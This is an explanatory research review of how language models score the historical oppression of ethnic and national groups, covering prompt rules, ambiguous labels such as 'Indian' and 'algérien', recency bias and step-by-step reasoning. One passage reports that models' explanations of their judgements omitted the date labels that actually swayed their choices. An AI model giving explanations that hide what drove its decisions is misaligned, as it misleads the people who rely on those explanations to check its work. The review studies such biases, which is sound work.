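*Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) describes a way to separate the effect of a definition from the effect of its wording. The researchers replaced only the definition of a concept, such as protest or terrorism, and kept the rest of the prompt fixed. They also measured how much the answers change when only the wording does, which they call the paraphrase floor, and counted an effect of the definition only if it exceeded that floor. To apply this to the oppression scores, researchers would write several paraphrases of both the plain and the rule-guided prompts and credit the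 rules only with the difference beyond the floor.

Two models improved by roughly ten points each, which is some evidence that the rules worked, since arbitrary changes in wording should hurt about as often as they help. But Tran and colleagues wrote the rules after seeing what simpler prompts got wrong, and the same team produced the labels, so the rules may partly describe the coders' own habits. Testing the rules on new responses labelled by other people would give stronger evidence.

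The experiment also doesn't measure stereotyping or recency bias separately. It records only whether a score is close to the label. A model could match the coders' high score for Black Americans by relying on a stereotype of them as poor rather than on American history. A model can also miss the label because it has too little information about a small group, which is neither stereotyping nor recency bias. To measure stereotyping, researchers would need enough cases in which the stereotype and the country's history point to different scores. They could then check whether the rules reduced errors more on those cases than on the rest. Recency bias would need its own test, such as adding a recent news item to the prompt to see whether the score changes.

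### Would newer models do better?

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of this test on models from 2026. The nearest evidence comes from Denney and DiGiuseppe, who tested several models against expert ratings from the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project. The project asks country specialists to rate political institutions, then uses a statistical model to combine their answers (typically six per rating) and adjust for differences in how they use the scale. The language models received only a country's name, the year 2023, and a question with its answer scale, so they had to supply the facts from memory, like the models that scored oppression. The test covered 53 indicators in 171 countries.

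GPT-6 Luna's answers had an average correlation of 0.63 with the experts' ratings, the same as GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Qwen3.8-27B, a current model with downloadable weights, reached 0.59. The best result was 0.68, from JEV, a commercial model that picks from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. The newer models had an advantage because the V-Dem ratings were public before their training, so the models may have learned some of the ratings directly. On another task, judging which of two European parties was further to the right, Luna's scale had an average correlation of 0.84 with expert placements, compared with 0.77 for the older GPT-3.5 in the original study.

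Luna is a low-cost model, so these figures are weak evidence of how the strongest systems of late 2026 would perform. They also come from a single version of each prompt. A more knowledgeable model might need the rules less, as GPT-4o mini seemed to, or it might follow them more closely and gain more. Finding out would require rerunning the test on such a model with both prompts.

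## Why do models misread national labels and some countries?

The largest errors in the oppression scores cluster around ambiguous words and around one country, Algeria. Tran and colleagues report these examples, among others:

| Response | Country | Coders' score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Indian" | United States | 2 | 5 (Gemini, step-by-step prompt) |
| "White" | Palestine | 1 | 4 |
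| "algérien", "Arabo-musulman" (Arab-Muslim), "magrebin" (from the Maghreb, or north-west Africa) | Algeria | 1 | 4 |
| "North African", "Nord-africaine" | Algeria | 4 | 2 (GPT-4o mini) |
| "Musulemane" (Muslim, feminine) | Algeria | 4 | 1 (Gemini) |

A model can misread a national label in two ways. It may take the label to mean a different group from the one the respondent had in mind. Or it may identify the right group but attribute the country's best-known history to people who didn't share it.

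"Indian" is a clear case of the wrong referent. Gemini's explanation described the violence and exclusion that Native Americans suffered, which would justify a 5 if the respondent were Native American. "White" in Palestine looks more like projection. The models' explanations emphasised the colonisation and legal discrimination that Palestinians in general have faced, and did not account for "White", the only word the respondent had supplied. GPT-3.5 did something similar with "Cornish/Irish" in Australia and "Blanca" in Brazil. In the Australian case it may have applied the history of the Irish under British rule, which is the kind of mistake the country rule was meant to prevent.

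In the Palestinian case, though, a 4 could be right. The coders assumed that a white person in Palestine is privileged, but a light-skinned Palestinian might also write "White". The score alone doesn't show whether a model misread the label or misused history. Researchers could test this by replacing the ambiguous word with a full description, such as "American whose family came from India". If the score drops to 2, the model had misread the label. If a model still gives a 4 to "a member of Algeria's Arabic-speaking majority", the problem lies in how it uses history.

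"Algérien" doesn't fit neatly into either type. The models justified their 4s by citing the legacy of colonisation. They may have identified the right group and cited its own history, but given that history more weight than the coders did.

The distinction matters because a rule about how to read a word can only fix what the model takes that word to refer to. The national-label rule clearly covers only one response in the table, "algérien". "White", "Arabo-musulman" and "North African" are not nationalities. "Indian" is a nationality, but the rule's phrase "the dominant racial or ethnic group in that country" doesn't specify whether "that country" is India or the United States.

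### Did the Algerian errors survive the rules?

Tran and colleagues don't say which prompts led to the Algerian 4s, but their error counts narrow the possibilities. Across all three prompts, at most 25 answers were three levels too high, with 14 from GPT-3.5, 2 from Gemini and at most 9 from GPT-4o mini. The limit for GPT-4o mini follows from the total distance between its answers and the labels.

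The error was less consistent than the paper's wording ("consistently scored as 4s") suggests. If all three models had given a 4 to "algérien", "Arabo-musulman" and "magrebin" with all three prompts, these labels alone would have produced at least 27 errors. One of Gemini's two errors was "Indian", so Gemini gave a 4 to a member of Algeria's majority at most once.

The step-by-step prompt produced 11 of the answers that were three levels too high and the rule-guided prompt produced 7, which leaves at most 7 for the plain prompt. The rules therefore didn't reduce errors of this size compared with the plain prompt, and some of the rule-guided prompt's 7 may well be answers about Algerians. The large errors that the rules did remove were mostly off by two levels. The rule-guided prompt gave no answers three levels too low, so Gemini's 1 for "Musulemane" must have come from one of the other two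 prompts.

Part of the trouble in Algeria comes from the reference labels. "Magrebin" and "North African" mean nearly the same thing, yet the coders gave a 1 to one and a 4 to the other. They also gave "Arabo-musulman" a 1 and "Musulemane" a 4, though almost everyone in Algeria is Muslim. They may have had reasons, such as taking "North African" as a sign of Amazigh (Berber) descent, which would place the respondent in a minority. But nothing in the six rules would lead a model to the same distinction, and a model that gives both near-synonyms the same score will be off by at least two levels on at least one of them.

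### The case for the national-label rule

The rule depends on what linguists call markedness. In many pairs of words, one is the default and the other carries an extra mark. "Lion" can stand for the whole species, while "lioness" specifies a female. Labels for people often work similarly, with the dominant group as the default and an adjective added for everyone else. If respondents follow this habit, someone who writes only "American" is more likely to be white than someone who adds another word.

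AI models have learned from their training data to mention race or ethnicity less often for white people than for others. In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) tested CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on photographs of faces. CLIP could choose either "a photo of a person" or a caption that named a race or ethnicity. It chose "a photo of a person" for 47.9% of white people, but for no more than 5% of people in each of five other groups: Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian, and Latino or Hispanic.

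Models that write text show a related pattern. *Marked Personas* (2023) found that the words distinguishing ChatGPT's descriptions of white people included hobbies and fields of work ("hiking", "fishing", "finance", "marketing"), while those for Black people included words associated with oppression ("resilience", "racism", "discrimination", "systemic"). *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that models still describe non-white characters mainly through their relationship to their demographic identity, with words such as "heritage" and "culture".

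The evidence from people is strong for the word "American". Devos and Banaji (2005), in *American = White?*, found in six studies that people associated African and Asian Americans with the category "American" less than they did white Americans. In one task, described in *Ancestry inferences from DNA testing results*, 135 students rated how American each group was on a seven-point scale. Although the instructions asked them to think only of US citizens who were born and lived in the country, the students rated white Americans highest, then Black Americans, then Asian Americans. Devos and Banaji also used implicit association tests, which measure how easily people pair two categories. Participants paired American symbols more easily with the names of white Europeans, who aren't American, than with the names of African Americans or Asian Americans.

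In *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) adapted some of these studies for models. They gave photographs of people who had stated their own race to BLIP, a model that answers questions about images, and asked it whether each person was an American. BLIP answered yes for 97% of the white people, 68% of the Black people, 61% of the Latino people and 3% of the Asian people. When they asked which state the person lived in, it answered "China" for 53% of the Asian people.

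This evidence shows that the rule matches a common use of the word "American". But it is odd to cite it in the rule's favour, because Wolfe and Caliskan present the association between "American" and "white" as a bias that harms the people it excludes. Reading "American" as "white American" is itself a kind of stereotyping, so the rule shouldn't count as a rule against stereotyping. It may still be useful, since a one-word answer often contains no other evidence.

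The evidence is also strongest where the rule is needed least. A model that already associates "American" with white people will tend to score the word low when it appears alone, even without the rule. The rule is needed more for "algérien", which none of these studies tested. In French writing about France, "algérien" often refers to an immigrant minority, so a model trained on a lot of such writing may have learned to associate the word with that minority by default.

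### Who writes only their nationality?

Studies of association measure how observers see other people. The rule needs something different, which is the share of people writing a bare national label who actually belong to the dominant group. Suppose that this group makes up a fraction *p* of the population, that a fraction *a* of its members would answer with their nationality alone, and that a fraction *b* of everyone else would. Among the bare national labels, the dominant group's share is then

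*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

In a hypothetical country, the dominant group is 60% of the population, and 10% of its members give only a nationality, compared with 5% of everyone else. The dominant group then makes up 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02), or 75%, of the people who give only a nationality, so the rule assigns one in four of these respondents to the wrong group. If the dominant group were 45% of the population and everyone were equally likely to answer this way, the rule would be wrong more often than right.

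These mistakes don't average out over a large sample, because the rule always errs in the same direction. In the first example, suppose the misassigned respondents should have scored 4. People who wrote only their nationality would then have a true average of 1.75, but the rule would give them all a 1. A health researcher comparing them with other respondents would underestimate how much oppression they had faced.

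*b* may be higher than outsiders expect. Cheryan and Monin (2005) studied identity denial, in which other people don't accept someone as a member of a group that person belongs to. They cite earlier research in which minorities, including Moroccans and Turks in the Netherlands, felt more attached to the host country than other people believed. Devos and Banaji found that African American participants, unlike Asian American ones, did not associate "American" more with white people than with their own group. A Black respondent may therefore consider "American" a complete answer. The rule's accuracy depends on how often people from minorities give only their nationality when a survey asks about ethnic background, and these studies don't establish that.

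### Where "dominant" is a poor guide

A country's dominant group may not be its largest, and Brazil is the obvious example in this sample. Nearly half of the Brazilians in Telles and Paschel's surveys chose *pardo*. Counting Black Brazilians as well, white Brazilians are probably less than half of the population, yet the rule would presumably select them. A respondent who writes only "brasileira" could easily be *pardo*, and the rule would treat her as white.

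The rule also fits badly where a colonial or foreign power ruled the majority. If a respondent in Palestine writes "Palestinian", a national label with no added word, the model should read it as the country's dominant group, and the most privileged groups score 1. Yet Tran and colleagues refer to the systemic oppression of Palestinians when they explain the error over "White", so the model must either break the rule or give a score that they would presumably reject. Puerto Rico poses a milder version of the problem. Puerto Ricans are the majority on the island, but the scale doesn't specify whether to compare them with its other residents or with the population of the United States, which governs the island.

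Algeria and Madagascar are both former French colonies where the majority now governs. Together with Palestine and Puerto Rico, they supply 110 of the 334 responses, about a third. Only some of those responses are national labels, but the word "dominant" is ambiguous for all of them, because the prompt doesn't specify over whom a group must be dominant, or since when.

A more cautious rule would tell the model to flag a bare national label as unclear. Researchers could then score it twice, once as the dominant group and once as the largest or most likely minority, and check whether their conclusions change. Better still, the survey could ask for two or three sentences, as Wang and colleagues did, since a second sentence would often reveal what the respondent meant by "American" or "Indian".

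### Agreement by country

For each country, Tran and colleagues report a single Pearson correlation between the models' scores and the coders' scores. The last column below adds a rough 95% interval, based on the number of respondents.

| Country | Responses | Correlation | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 50 | 0.86 | 0.76 to 0.92 |
| Canada | 43 | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.91 |
| United States | 49 | 0.82 | 0.70 to 0.89 |
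| Australia | 50 | 0.81 | 0.69 to 0.89 |
| Puerto Rico | 49 | 0.75 | 0.59 to 0.85 |
| Finland | 11 | 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.93 |
| Palestine | 14 | 0.73 | 0.33 to 0.91 |
| Sweden | 21 | 0.67 | 0.34 to 0.85 |
| Algeria | 35 | 0.52 | 0.23 to 0.73 |
| Madagascar | 12 | 0.50 | −0.10 to 0.83 |

The intervals are calculated with Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation *r* into *z* = artanh(*r*), with a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3). For Madagascar, which has twelve respondents, *z* is 0.549 and the standard error is 1/√9, or 0.333. The range within 1.96 standard errors of *z* is −0.104 to 1.203, which converts back to correlations of −0.10 to 0.83. The data are therefore compatible with anything from no relationship to a very close one. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the method assumes independent respondents and roughly bell-shaped data, and these scores satisfy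 neither assumption well.

Most of the ranking could be chance. Finland's interval contains every other country's correlation. But Algeria's interval doesn't overlap with Brazil's, so the models probably agreed with the coders less in Algeria than in Brazil, even if the labels are part of the reason.

A correlation also depends on how much the groups in a country vary. Suppose the coders give six people a 2 and six people a 3, and a model matches nine of the twelve ratings and misses the other three by one level. The correlation would be only about 0.5. If the coders had spread the twelve people evenly over all five levels, three one-level misses would give a correlation of about 0.95.

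This may have happened in Madagascar. Tran and colleagues report that most of the scores there differed from the coders' by a single level, with no major divergences, and they attribute the low correlation to the small sample. But a small sample makes a correlation less certain and doesn't in itself lower it. Low variety among the Malagasy respondents would explain both the small errors and the low correlation. Each country's mean absolute error would better indicate whether the models did badly there.

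Tran and colleagues suggest that models do better in Western countries whose histories are well documented, and worse where the history is more complex or less represented in training data. The countries with the highest correlations, Brazil, Canada, the United States and Australia, fit this reasonably well. Sweden doesn't, since it is Western and well documented but has a lower correlation than Palestine and Puerto Rico. The explanation also doesn't fit the models' reasoning about Algeria. They correctly identified France as its former coloniser but, according to the coders, were wrong about who is oppressed there now.

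### Do models know enough history?

*Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* offers an outside check on what models know. The 2024 benchmark draws on records of 600 past societies in Seshat, a database compiled by historians and other scholars. According to the paper, these records contain about 36,000 data points and rest on more than 2,700 scholarly references. Each question asks whether a characteristic was present, inferred present, inferred absent, or absent in a named society during a stated period.

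According to CSH, a research institute in Vienna that helped to build the test, GPT-4 Turbo had the highest balanced accuracy of the seven models, at 46%, and Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest, at 33.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on each of the four answers, so a model that always chose the most common answer would get 25%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page lists GPT-4 Turbo at 53%, probably because it uses the plain share of correct answers, which a model can raise by favouring common answers.

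One of the researchers, del Rio-Chanona, said that the models did poorly on topics such as discrimination and social mobility. Those topics are close to what an oppression score requires, so this result is more worrying than the overall accuracy. In other ways the test is a poor match, because it covers specialist facts about past societies, whereas scoring "algérien" takes only the broad outline of modern Algerian history. The tested models are also about two years old, and stronger ones would probably score higher.

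### Ratings of democracy and press freedom

Rating a country's institutions is closer to the oppression task, because it requires both knowledge and judgement. In March 2025, in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, Weidmann, Faulborn and García asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B the questions that the V-Dem project puts to its country experts, such as whether the media are biased against opposition parties. The models couldn't have memorised the experts' ratings, because V-Dem published them after both models' training data ended. Denney and DiGiuseppe later reran this test on newer models.

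The models' answers correlated fairly well with the experts' ratings, though less for Llama (0.50 on average) than for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o rated about 80% of countries as less democratic than the experts did, by an average of 0.28 levels over all countries, while Llama rated 97% of them as more democratic, by an average of 0.5 levels. Correlations don't measure this kind of consistent difference, so those from the rerun don't show whether newer models still rate countries as more or less democratic than experts do.

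Weidmann and colleagues measured how hard a country is to judge by the standard deviation of the individual experts' ratings. It was around 0.25 for Denmark and Switzerland and around 1.25 for Rwanda and Libya, and generally higher in poorer and less democratic countries. Both models matched the experts almost perfectly on countries where the experts agreed with each other, but GPT-4o was too pessimistic and Llama too optimistic about countries where the experts disagreed.

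Weidmann and colleagues suggest that limited knowledge of non-Western countries could explain this. Part of Llama's pattern may also come from the scale. Denmark is near the top of most indicators, so a model that tends to rate countries too high has little room to overrate it. The scale can't explain GPT-4o's pattern, because GPT-4o had plenty of room to underrate Denmark and mostly didn't.

If the same holds for oppression, models should differ most from the coders on groups that experts would dispute. Experts seem likely to disagree, for example, about whether colonisation should still raise the score of Algeria's majority. Testing this would require separate scores from several coders, which would also show whether experts agree that the models misjudge "algérien".

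*The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues, June 2025) compared six models' ratings of press freedom in 180 countries with the World Press Freedom Index, which experts help to compile. All six models tended to rate countries too low. DeepSeek underrated 71% of countries and ChatGPT 97%, though the paper's abstract gives the top figure as 93%. On a 100-point scale, the average shortfall ranged from about 6 points for DeepSeek to about 17 for ChatGPT.

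The models underrated the freest countries most, whereas in the democracy test the gaps were widest for less democratic countries. Loaiza and colleagues attribute the underrating to criticism in the training data, because journalists in free countries can report on attacks against the press while authoritarian governments suppress such reports. A model could similarly give a worse oppression score to a country that has thoroughly investigated its own past than to one that censored its historians. However, almost any imperfect rater would underrate the freest countries somewhat, because ratings that contain errors tend to bunch towards the middle of the scale and so fall short at the top.

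Loaiza and colleagues also found that five of the six models rated their home country more favourably than their general pattern would predict. DeepSeek put China nearly 20 points above the index. Gemini and ChatGPT favoured the United States, but didn't necessarily rate it above the index. All three models in the oppression study come from Google and OpenAI, so the study can't show whether a Chinese or French model would score groups in the United States or Algeria differently.

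### Would several models be better than one?

Weidmann and colleagues averaged the scores from GPT-4o and Llama, and the gap with the experts shrank to about 0.1 levels for both easy and hard countries. This worked because one model's scores were too pessimistic and the other's too optimistic. In the oppression study, all three models overestimated more often than they underestimated, so averaging their scores would leave much of the error. Researchers would first have to compare each model's scores with human scores, then choose models that err in opposite directions.

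Agreement between models is also limited evidence that they are right. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026), which used four models to code the political development of twelve countries, treats agreement as evidence of reliability, not accuracy, because models trained on overlapping texts can share a bias. The whole exercise took about 1,600 model calls and cost about $15, and the paper recommends using models for a cheap first pass so that experts can focus on contested cases. For oppression scores, a first pass could flag "Indian" in the United States if some models read it as Native American and others didn't. It would miss any group that every model misjudged in the same way, so experts would also need to check a random sample of the cases on which the models agreed.

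## Do models give too much weight to recent events, and can a rule prevent it?

Nobody seems to have measured whether models overweight recent events when they rate historical oppression. Tran and colleagues report this bias only from their preliminary experiments and give no numbers. Their later error analysis lists misread answers, too much or too little weight on particular instances of oppression, and invented details, but they attribute none of these errors to overweighting recent events. Some of the largest errors suggest the opposite bias, since the models based their ratings of 4 in Algeria on French colonial rule, which ended in 1962.

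Researchers also use "recency bias" to mean at least three things. A model may favour whatever comes last in its prompt. It may favour a document with a newer date. Or it may treat recent events as representative of a group's whole history, which is the fault the no-evidence rule targets. A model could have any one of these biases without the others.

The bias towards the end of a prompt matters least here, because an oppression prompt contains one respondent and no sequence of events. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash choose between two options 100 times, showing them after each round what both options had paid. In one task, the safe option always paid 0, while the risky one usually paid 1 but lost 10 a tenth of the time. After a loss of 10, the models mostly avoided the risky option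 for one round and then went back to it. Over four such tasks, the models chose the option that had just paid more 78–91% of the time, compared with 67% for 110 people. This bias could matter in an oppression prompt if a researcher pasted in a chronology of the group's history, since chronologies usually end with the latest events.

### Do models prefer newer dates?

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested whether dates affect how seven models rank search results by relevance. For each of 129 queries, a model ranked 100 passages without dates, then ranked the same passages with an invented publication date in front of each. The passage ranked lowest in the first round got 2025, the one above it 2024, and so on up to the top passage, which got 1926. In the second round, the average year of the top ten rose by 0.82 years for the least affected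 model and 4.78 years for the most affected.

This shift is small compared with the 90-year rise in the average if the models had ranked by date alone, which would have reversed the order. Some of the shift may not come from the dates. The top ten passages started with the ten oldest dates, so any reshuffling could only raise their average year. Fang and colleagues describe no run with the dates in the opposite order, which would have separated a preference for newer dates from ordinary instability. Their test on pairs of equally relevant passages has the same weakness. They dated the passage a model had preferred 1980 and the other 2025, and the model switched in 9–25% of cases, depending on the model.

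In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), six models picked the better of two answers, one labelled as old (1950) and the other as new (2025), and then judged the same pair with the labels swapped. On explanations of factual topics, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it was labelled as new. The difference on creative writing was 16 points for GPT-4o and 71 points for Claude 3 Haiku. A newer date can be a sensible reason to trust a factual answer, but it probably doesn't make a story better.

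The dates never appeared in most models' explanations of their choices. They appeared in about half of Gemma 3's and Qwen3's explanations on factual topics, but almost never in those on creative writing, where the date labels still affected the models' choices. A model's explanation of an oppression score is therefore a poor check for recency bias.

These studies show that models can treat a date as a sign of quality or relevance. But the studies changed only the date labels on passages and answers, so they don't show that a model rating a group gives the events of 2020 more weight than those of 1820.

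### How well do models answer questions about the past?

Questions about old law are a closer match, because a model has to set aside what is true now. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives the example of a German police officer who orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking a judge, although one is available. This was unlawful at the time, but a change in the law that August would have allowed it. Prior and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 on 197 questions that depended on superseded law. When answering the simpler questions from memory, the models averaged between 0.37 and 0.54 for reaching the right conclusion, even though many of the questions had only two possible answers.

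The researchers tested for recency bias by splitting the questions at 30 October 2014. With web search, the models scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher on the more recent questions. Without it, there was no significant difference. The researchers call their evidence of recency bias mixed. The comparison is also indirect, because a model can do worse on a 2008 case by having less information about the law of that period rather than by giving too much weight to current law.

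Tran and colleagues' models answered from memory, so the one condition with a significant effect doesn't apply to their scores. It could apply to anyone who asks a chatbot with web search to rate a group. It could also apply if future work follows Tran and colleagues' suggestion to retrieve material on each country's history and add it to the prompt. Prior and colleagues found that filtering the sources by date before the model saw them raised the range of scores on the simpler questions to 0.48–0.83. With the filter, the model didn't have to decide which period's law to use.

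Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Who Warmed the Archives?*, found that models' errors in rating historical weather changed with the date of the source. Models from six companies read 702 quotations about the weather, mostly in German and written between 1500 and 2000, and rated how warm or cold the month had been for its time and place on a scale from −3 to +3. Compared with an index compiled by climate historians, all six models rated months before 1800 too cold on average, and five rated later months too warm. The errors shifted toward warm by 0.13 to 0.34 points per century, though the year explained only about 1–5% of their variation.

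Creanga and Dinu suspect that the models apply a present-day assumption about warmth regardless of the period. As evidence, they report that the trend hardly changed in the four models they retested after removing explicit years and phrases such as "Anno Domini" from the quotations. But the cause remains uncertain. Archaic spelling still reveals a text's age, and they acknowledge that older text is harder to read and that the meaning of words for weather may have changed.

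The study does not directly address social groups, but its method would work well for them. Researchers could record when each group's legal exclusion ended and check whether errors in its oppression scores vary with that date. If models overweight recent events, they should underrate the oppression of groups whose worst treatment is long past.

### Does recent coverage dominate what models learn?

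News can change what a system trained on text associates with a group. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. In two decades of *New York Times* text, words related to Islam were closer to words like "terror" and "bomb" than words related to Christianity were. The association strengthened after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and again after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Associations with Russian names shifted sharply in the 1950s, early in the Cold War.

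Changes like these may not show up in an average. *Evaluating Short-Term Temporal Fluctuations of Social Biases in Social Media Data* (2024) includes a comparison of models trained on successive periods of English text from 1810 to 2000. Their overall bias scores stayed fairly stable, but particular types of bias, such as religious bias, varied more. A burst of news about one group could therefore distort that group's oppression score without changing a model's average error much.

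Other evidence suggests that models are slow to absorb recent events. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) points out that other sites have had little time to cite and copy new material, so training data contains less about very recent events than about equally important older ones. In *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested models on predicting events and found that the models favoured older knowledge, a tendency the researchers call nostalgia bias.

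These findings are compatible if "recent" refers to different spans of time. A model may have learned little about the last few months before its training ended, but far more about the decades since the web began than about the nineteenth century. For a question about centuries of oppression, the imbalance between those decades and earlier periods is probably the larger problem.

### Why the rule is hard to follow

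The no-evidence rule, which bars a model from inferring oppression from recent events, treats those events as separate from long history, though the two often overlap as evidence. Tran and colleagues' coders justified high scores for Black Americans and Ashkenazi Jews partly by "continuing structural violence", and recent events are the natural evidence that such violence is continuing. A model that ignored recent events completely would be following a stricter rule than the coders did.

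A model also can't easily identify where its associations come from. If it gives Palestinians a high score, that may reflect decades of displacement and legal restrictions, or recent news coverage of war, much of which also discusses the older history. There is some evidence that models keep a trace of when they learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained a small model on six sets of facts in sequence. They could distinguish early facts from late ones about 90% of the time using the model's internal activity, and they could train the model to report the stage at which it learned a fact with about 80% accuracy. But the order in which a model learns about events can differ from the order in which they happened, since its last week of training could include text about a massacre in 1937.

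*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) provides the nearest evidence on whether a prompt can stop a model from using later knowledge. It tested instructions to answer as if the model knew nothing after a given date. The instructions worked about 82.5% of the time on direct questions about something that had changed, such as who was president, but only about 19.2% of the time when later events affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model told to forget everything after 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2020, but it may answer 2021 because it still relies on its knowledge of the pandemic. Two models trained to reason before answering did much better on these indirect questions, at 48–72%.

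An oppression prompt resembles the indirect questions because it doesn't mention the recent events that might influence the score. It is harder than those questions in one respect, because the no-evidence rule doesn't specify a cutoff date. But the rule only requires a model to give recent events less weight, which may be easier than acting as if they had never happened.

A different prompt might help. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate the cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates before answering. On a filtered set of the indirect questions, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 50.5% to 66.4%. For oppression scores, the equivalent would be to have the model list dated laws and events before it gives a rating. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* used a similar method for political history, having models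 list the main events of each decade before scoring it. Its prompts also warned against judging a period by today's standards, but all four models received the same warning, so the results can't show how much difference it made.

### A test that would settle the matter

A direct test would vary whether the prompt includes a recent news item and whether it includes the no-evidence rule, giving four versions for the same group and country. All four should omit the other five rules, because the threshold rule alone could change the scores.

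The rule makes a low score the default, so it may lower every score without making the model any less sensitive to news. Suppose that a group scores 3 with the plain prompt, and 4 once the prompt includes the news item. With the rule, it scores 2 without the item and 3 with it. If the coders gave the group a 2, the rule has brought the model closer to them. But the item still adds one level, so the rule has done nothing about recency bias:

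(4 − 3) − (3 − 2) = 0.

If the score with the rule had stayed at 2 when the item was present, the result would have been (4 − 3) − (2 − 2) = 1, and the rule would have removed the whole effect.

The test needs some items that should change the score and others that shouldn't. A model that ignored all news would otherwise get full marks. These invented examples show the range:

| News item | Correct response |
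|---|---|
| A lone attacker injures members of a group with no history of exclusion | No change |
| A member of a long-excluded group wins a national election | No change |
| A new law restores a ban on owning land that a little-known group faced for generations | A higher score, if the model had underrated the group |
| A local football team wins a match | No change |

The election matters because recent good news can also distort a score, and the rule restricts only evidence that a group is oppressed. The football result shows how much scores change simply because the prompt is longer. Human coders should determine the correct response to each item, with one set scoring the group without the item and another scoring it with the item. They would also have to decide whether the rule allows recent events that continue an old pattern, such as the land law, because its wording can be read either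 way.

Researchers could add the label swap that Marioriyad and colleagues used, dating the same event 1925 in one version and 2025 in another. If the later date produces a higher score, the model is responding to recency and not just to the event. The groups should start with scores of 2 to 4, so that they have room to rise or fall on the 1-to-5 scale.

The test would not need to be large. If an irrelevant item changed 20% of scores without the rule and 10% with it, about 200 cases would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, based on the usual formula for comparing two proportions. With four prompts, that is 800 answers per model for each type of item.

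Putting news in the prompt would not measure the effect of news that a model absorbed in training. To study that, researchers could compare a version of a model trained before a burst of coverage about a group with a version trained after it. They would ask both versions to rate the oppression of that group, and of similar groups that stayed out of the news, up to a date before the coverage began. If only the newly prominent group's score rose, and the coverage hadn't revealed new historical facts, recent news would be the likely cause. Repeating the comparison with the no-evidence rule in the prompt would show whether the rule can correct for this effect.

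## Does step-by-step reasoning reduce stereotyping or add to it?

Asking the models to reason step by step made their oppression scores slightly less accurate, raising the mean absolute error on all three models by 0.04 to 0.14 levels compared with the plain prompt. On other tests of social bias, reasoning has helped some models a great deal and harmed others.

In the oppression study, GPT-4o mini matched fewer of the coders' labels with step-by-step reasoning, but its correlation with the coders rose. It ordered the groups slightly better while placing more of them at the wrong level. By the rough method used earlier for the rules, chance could explain the drop in accuracy on any one of the three models.

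### What the three questions ask

The step-by-step prompt's three questions are about past institutional oppression, the group's position in the dominant institutions, and its long-term disadvantage compared with dominant groups. One explanation for the poor result is that they direct attention to oppression. Two are about harm, and the last implies that the respondent doesn't belong to a dominant group. All three are about the past, so a model could answer them truthfully about Algeria's majority under French rule and still give a 4 where the coders gave a 1. None is about how severe the exclusion was, which is what separates a 3 from a 4. Of the 57 step-by-step answers that missed by two levels or more, 49 were too high.

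Another explanation is that the model misreads the label at the start and then bases its reasoning on that mistake, because each word a language model writes depends on the text before it. None of the three questions covers which group the respondent means. Once Gemini had taken "Indian" in the United States to mean Native American, it could answer all three correctly about the wrong group and arrive at a 5.

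The published totals fit each explanation on different models. In this table, a miss by two levels counts as one extra level, and a miss by three counts as two extra levels.

| Model | Wrong answers, plain → step-by-step | Extra levels, plain → step-by-step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 162 → 163 | 8 → 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 194 → 216 | 11 → 34 |
| GPT-4o mini | 140 → 155 | 14 → 11 |

Gemini was wrong about as often as before, but some of its errors became much larger, as would happen if it reasoned from a misreading. GPT-4o mini made more errors but fewer extreme ones, which would fit a general upward drift of one level. That drift is a guess, because Tran and colleagues don't publish the direction of one-level errors.

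The shared answer format puts the rating before the explanation, so a model that followed it strictly wrote its reasoning too late to affect the score. The wording of the questions could still have pushed the score up.

### Do models recover from a bad first step?

In *Self-Debias*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this by forcing models to begin their reasoning with a stereotype, such as the claim that a chief executive needs to be dominant and so the male candidate fits. The models then continued on their own. In 11.8% to 32.6% of cases they wrote a word like "Wait" or "But", which can signal a correction, but they usually went on to justify the stereotype.

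A model might not have written a forced first step on its own, so Feng and colleagues also examined 1,000 ordinary answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It got 89 wrong, and 29.2% of those errors contained a step that relied on a stereotype. The problem does arise without forcing, but most of the errors had some other cause.

Wu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Social Biases in LLM Reasoning*, provide perhaps the clearest evidence that models have trouble recovering from bad reasoning. They took questions that a Llama model had answered correctly by itself but a reasoning model had answered wrongly, and gave Llama the reasoning model's full train of thought. Llama then answered 5% of the questions correctly. When the researchers first deleted every step that GPT-4o had rated as at all biased, Llama answered 57% correctly. In the same test, deleting these steps raised a larger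 Qwen model's accuracy from 16% to 88%.

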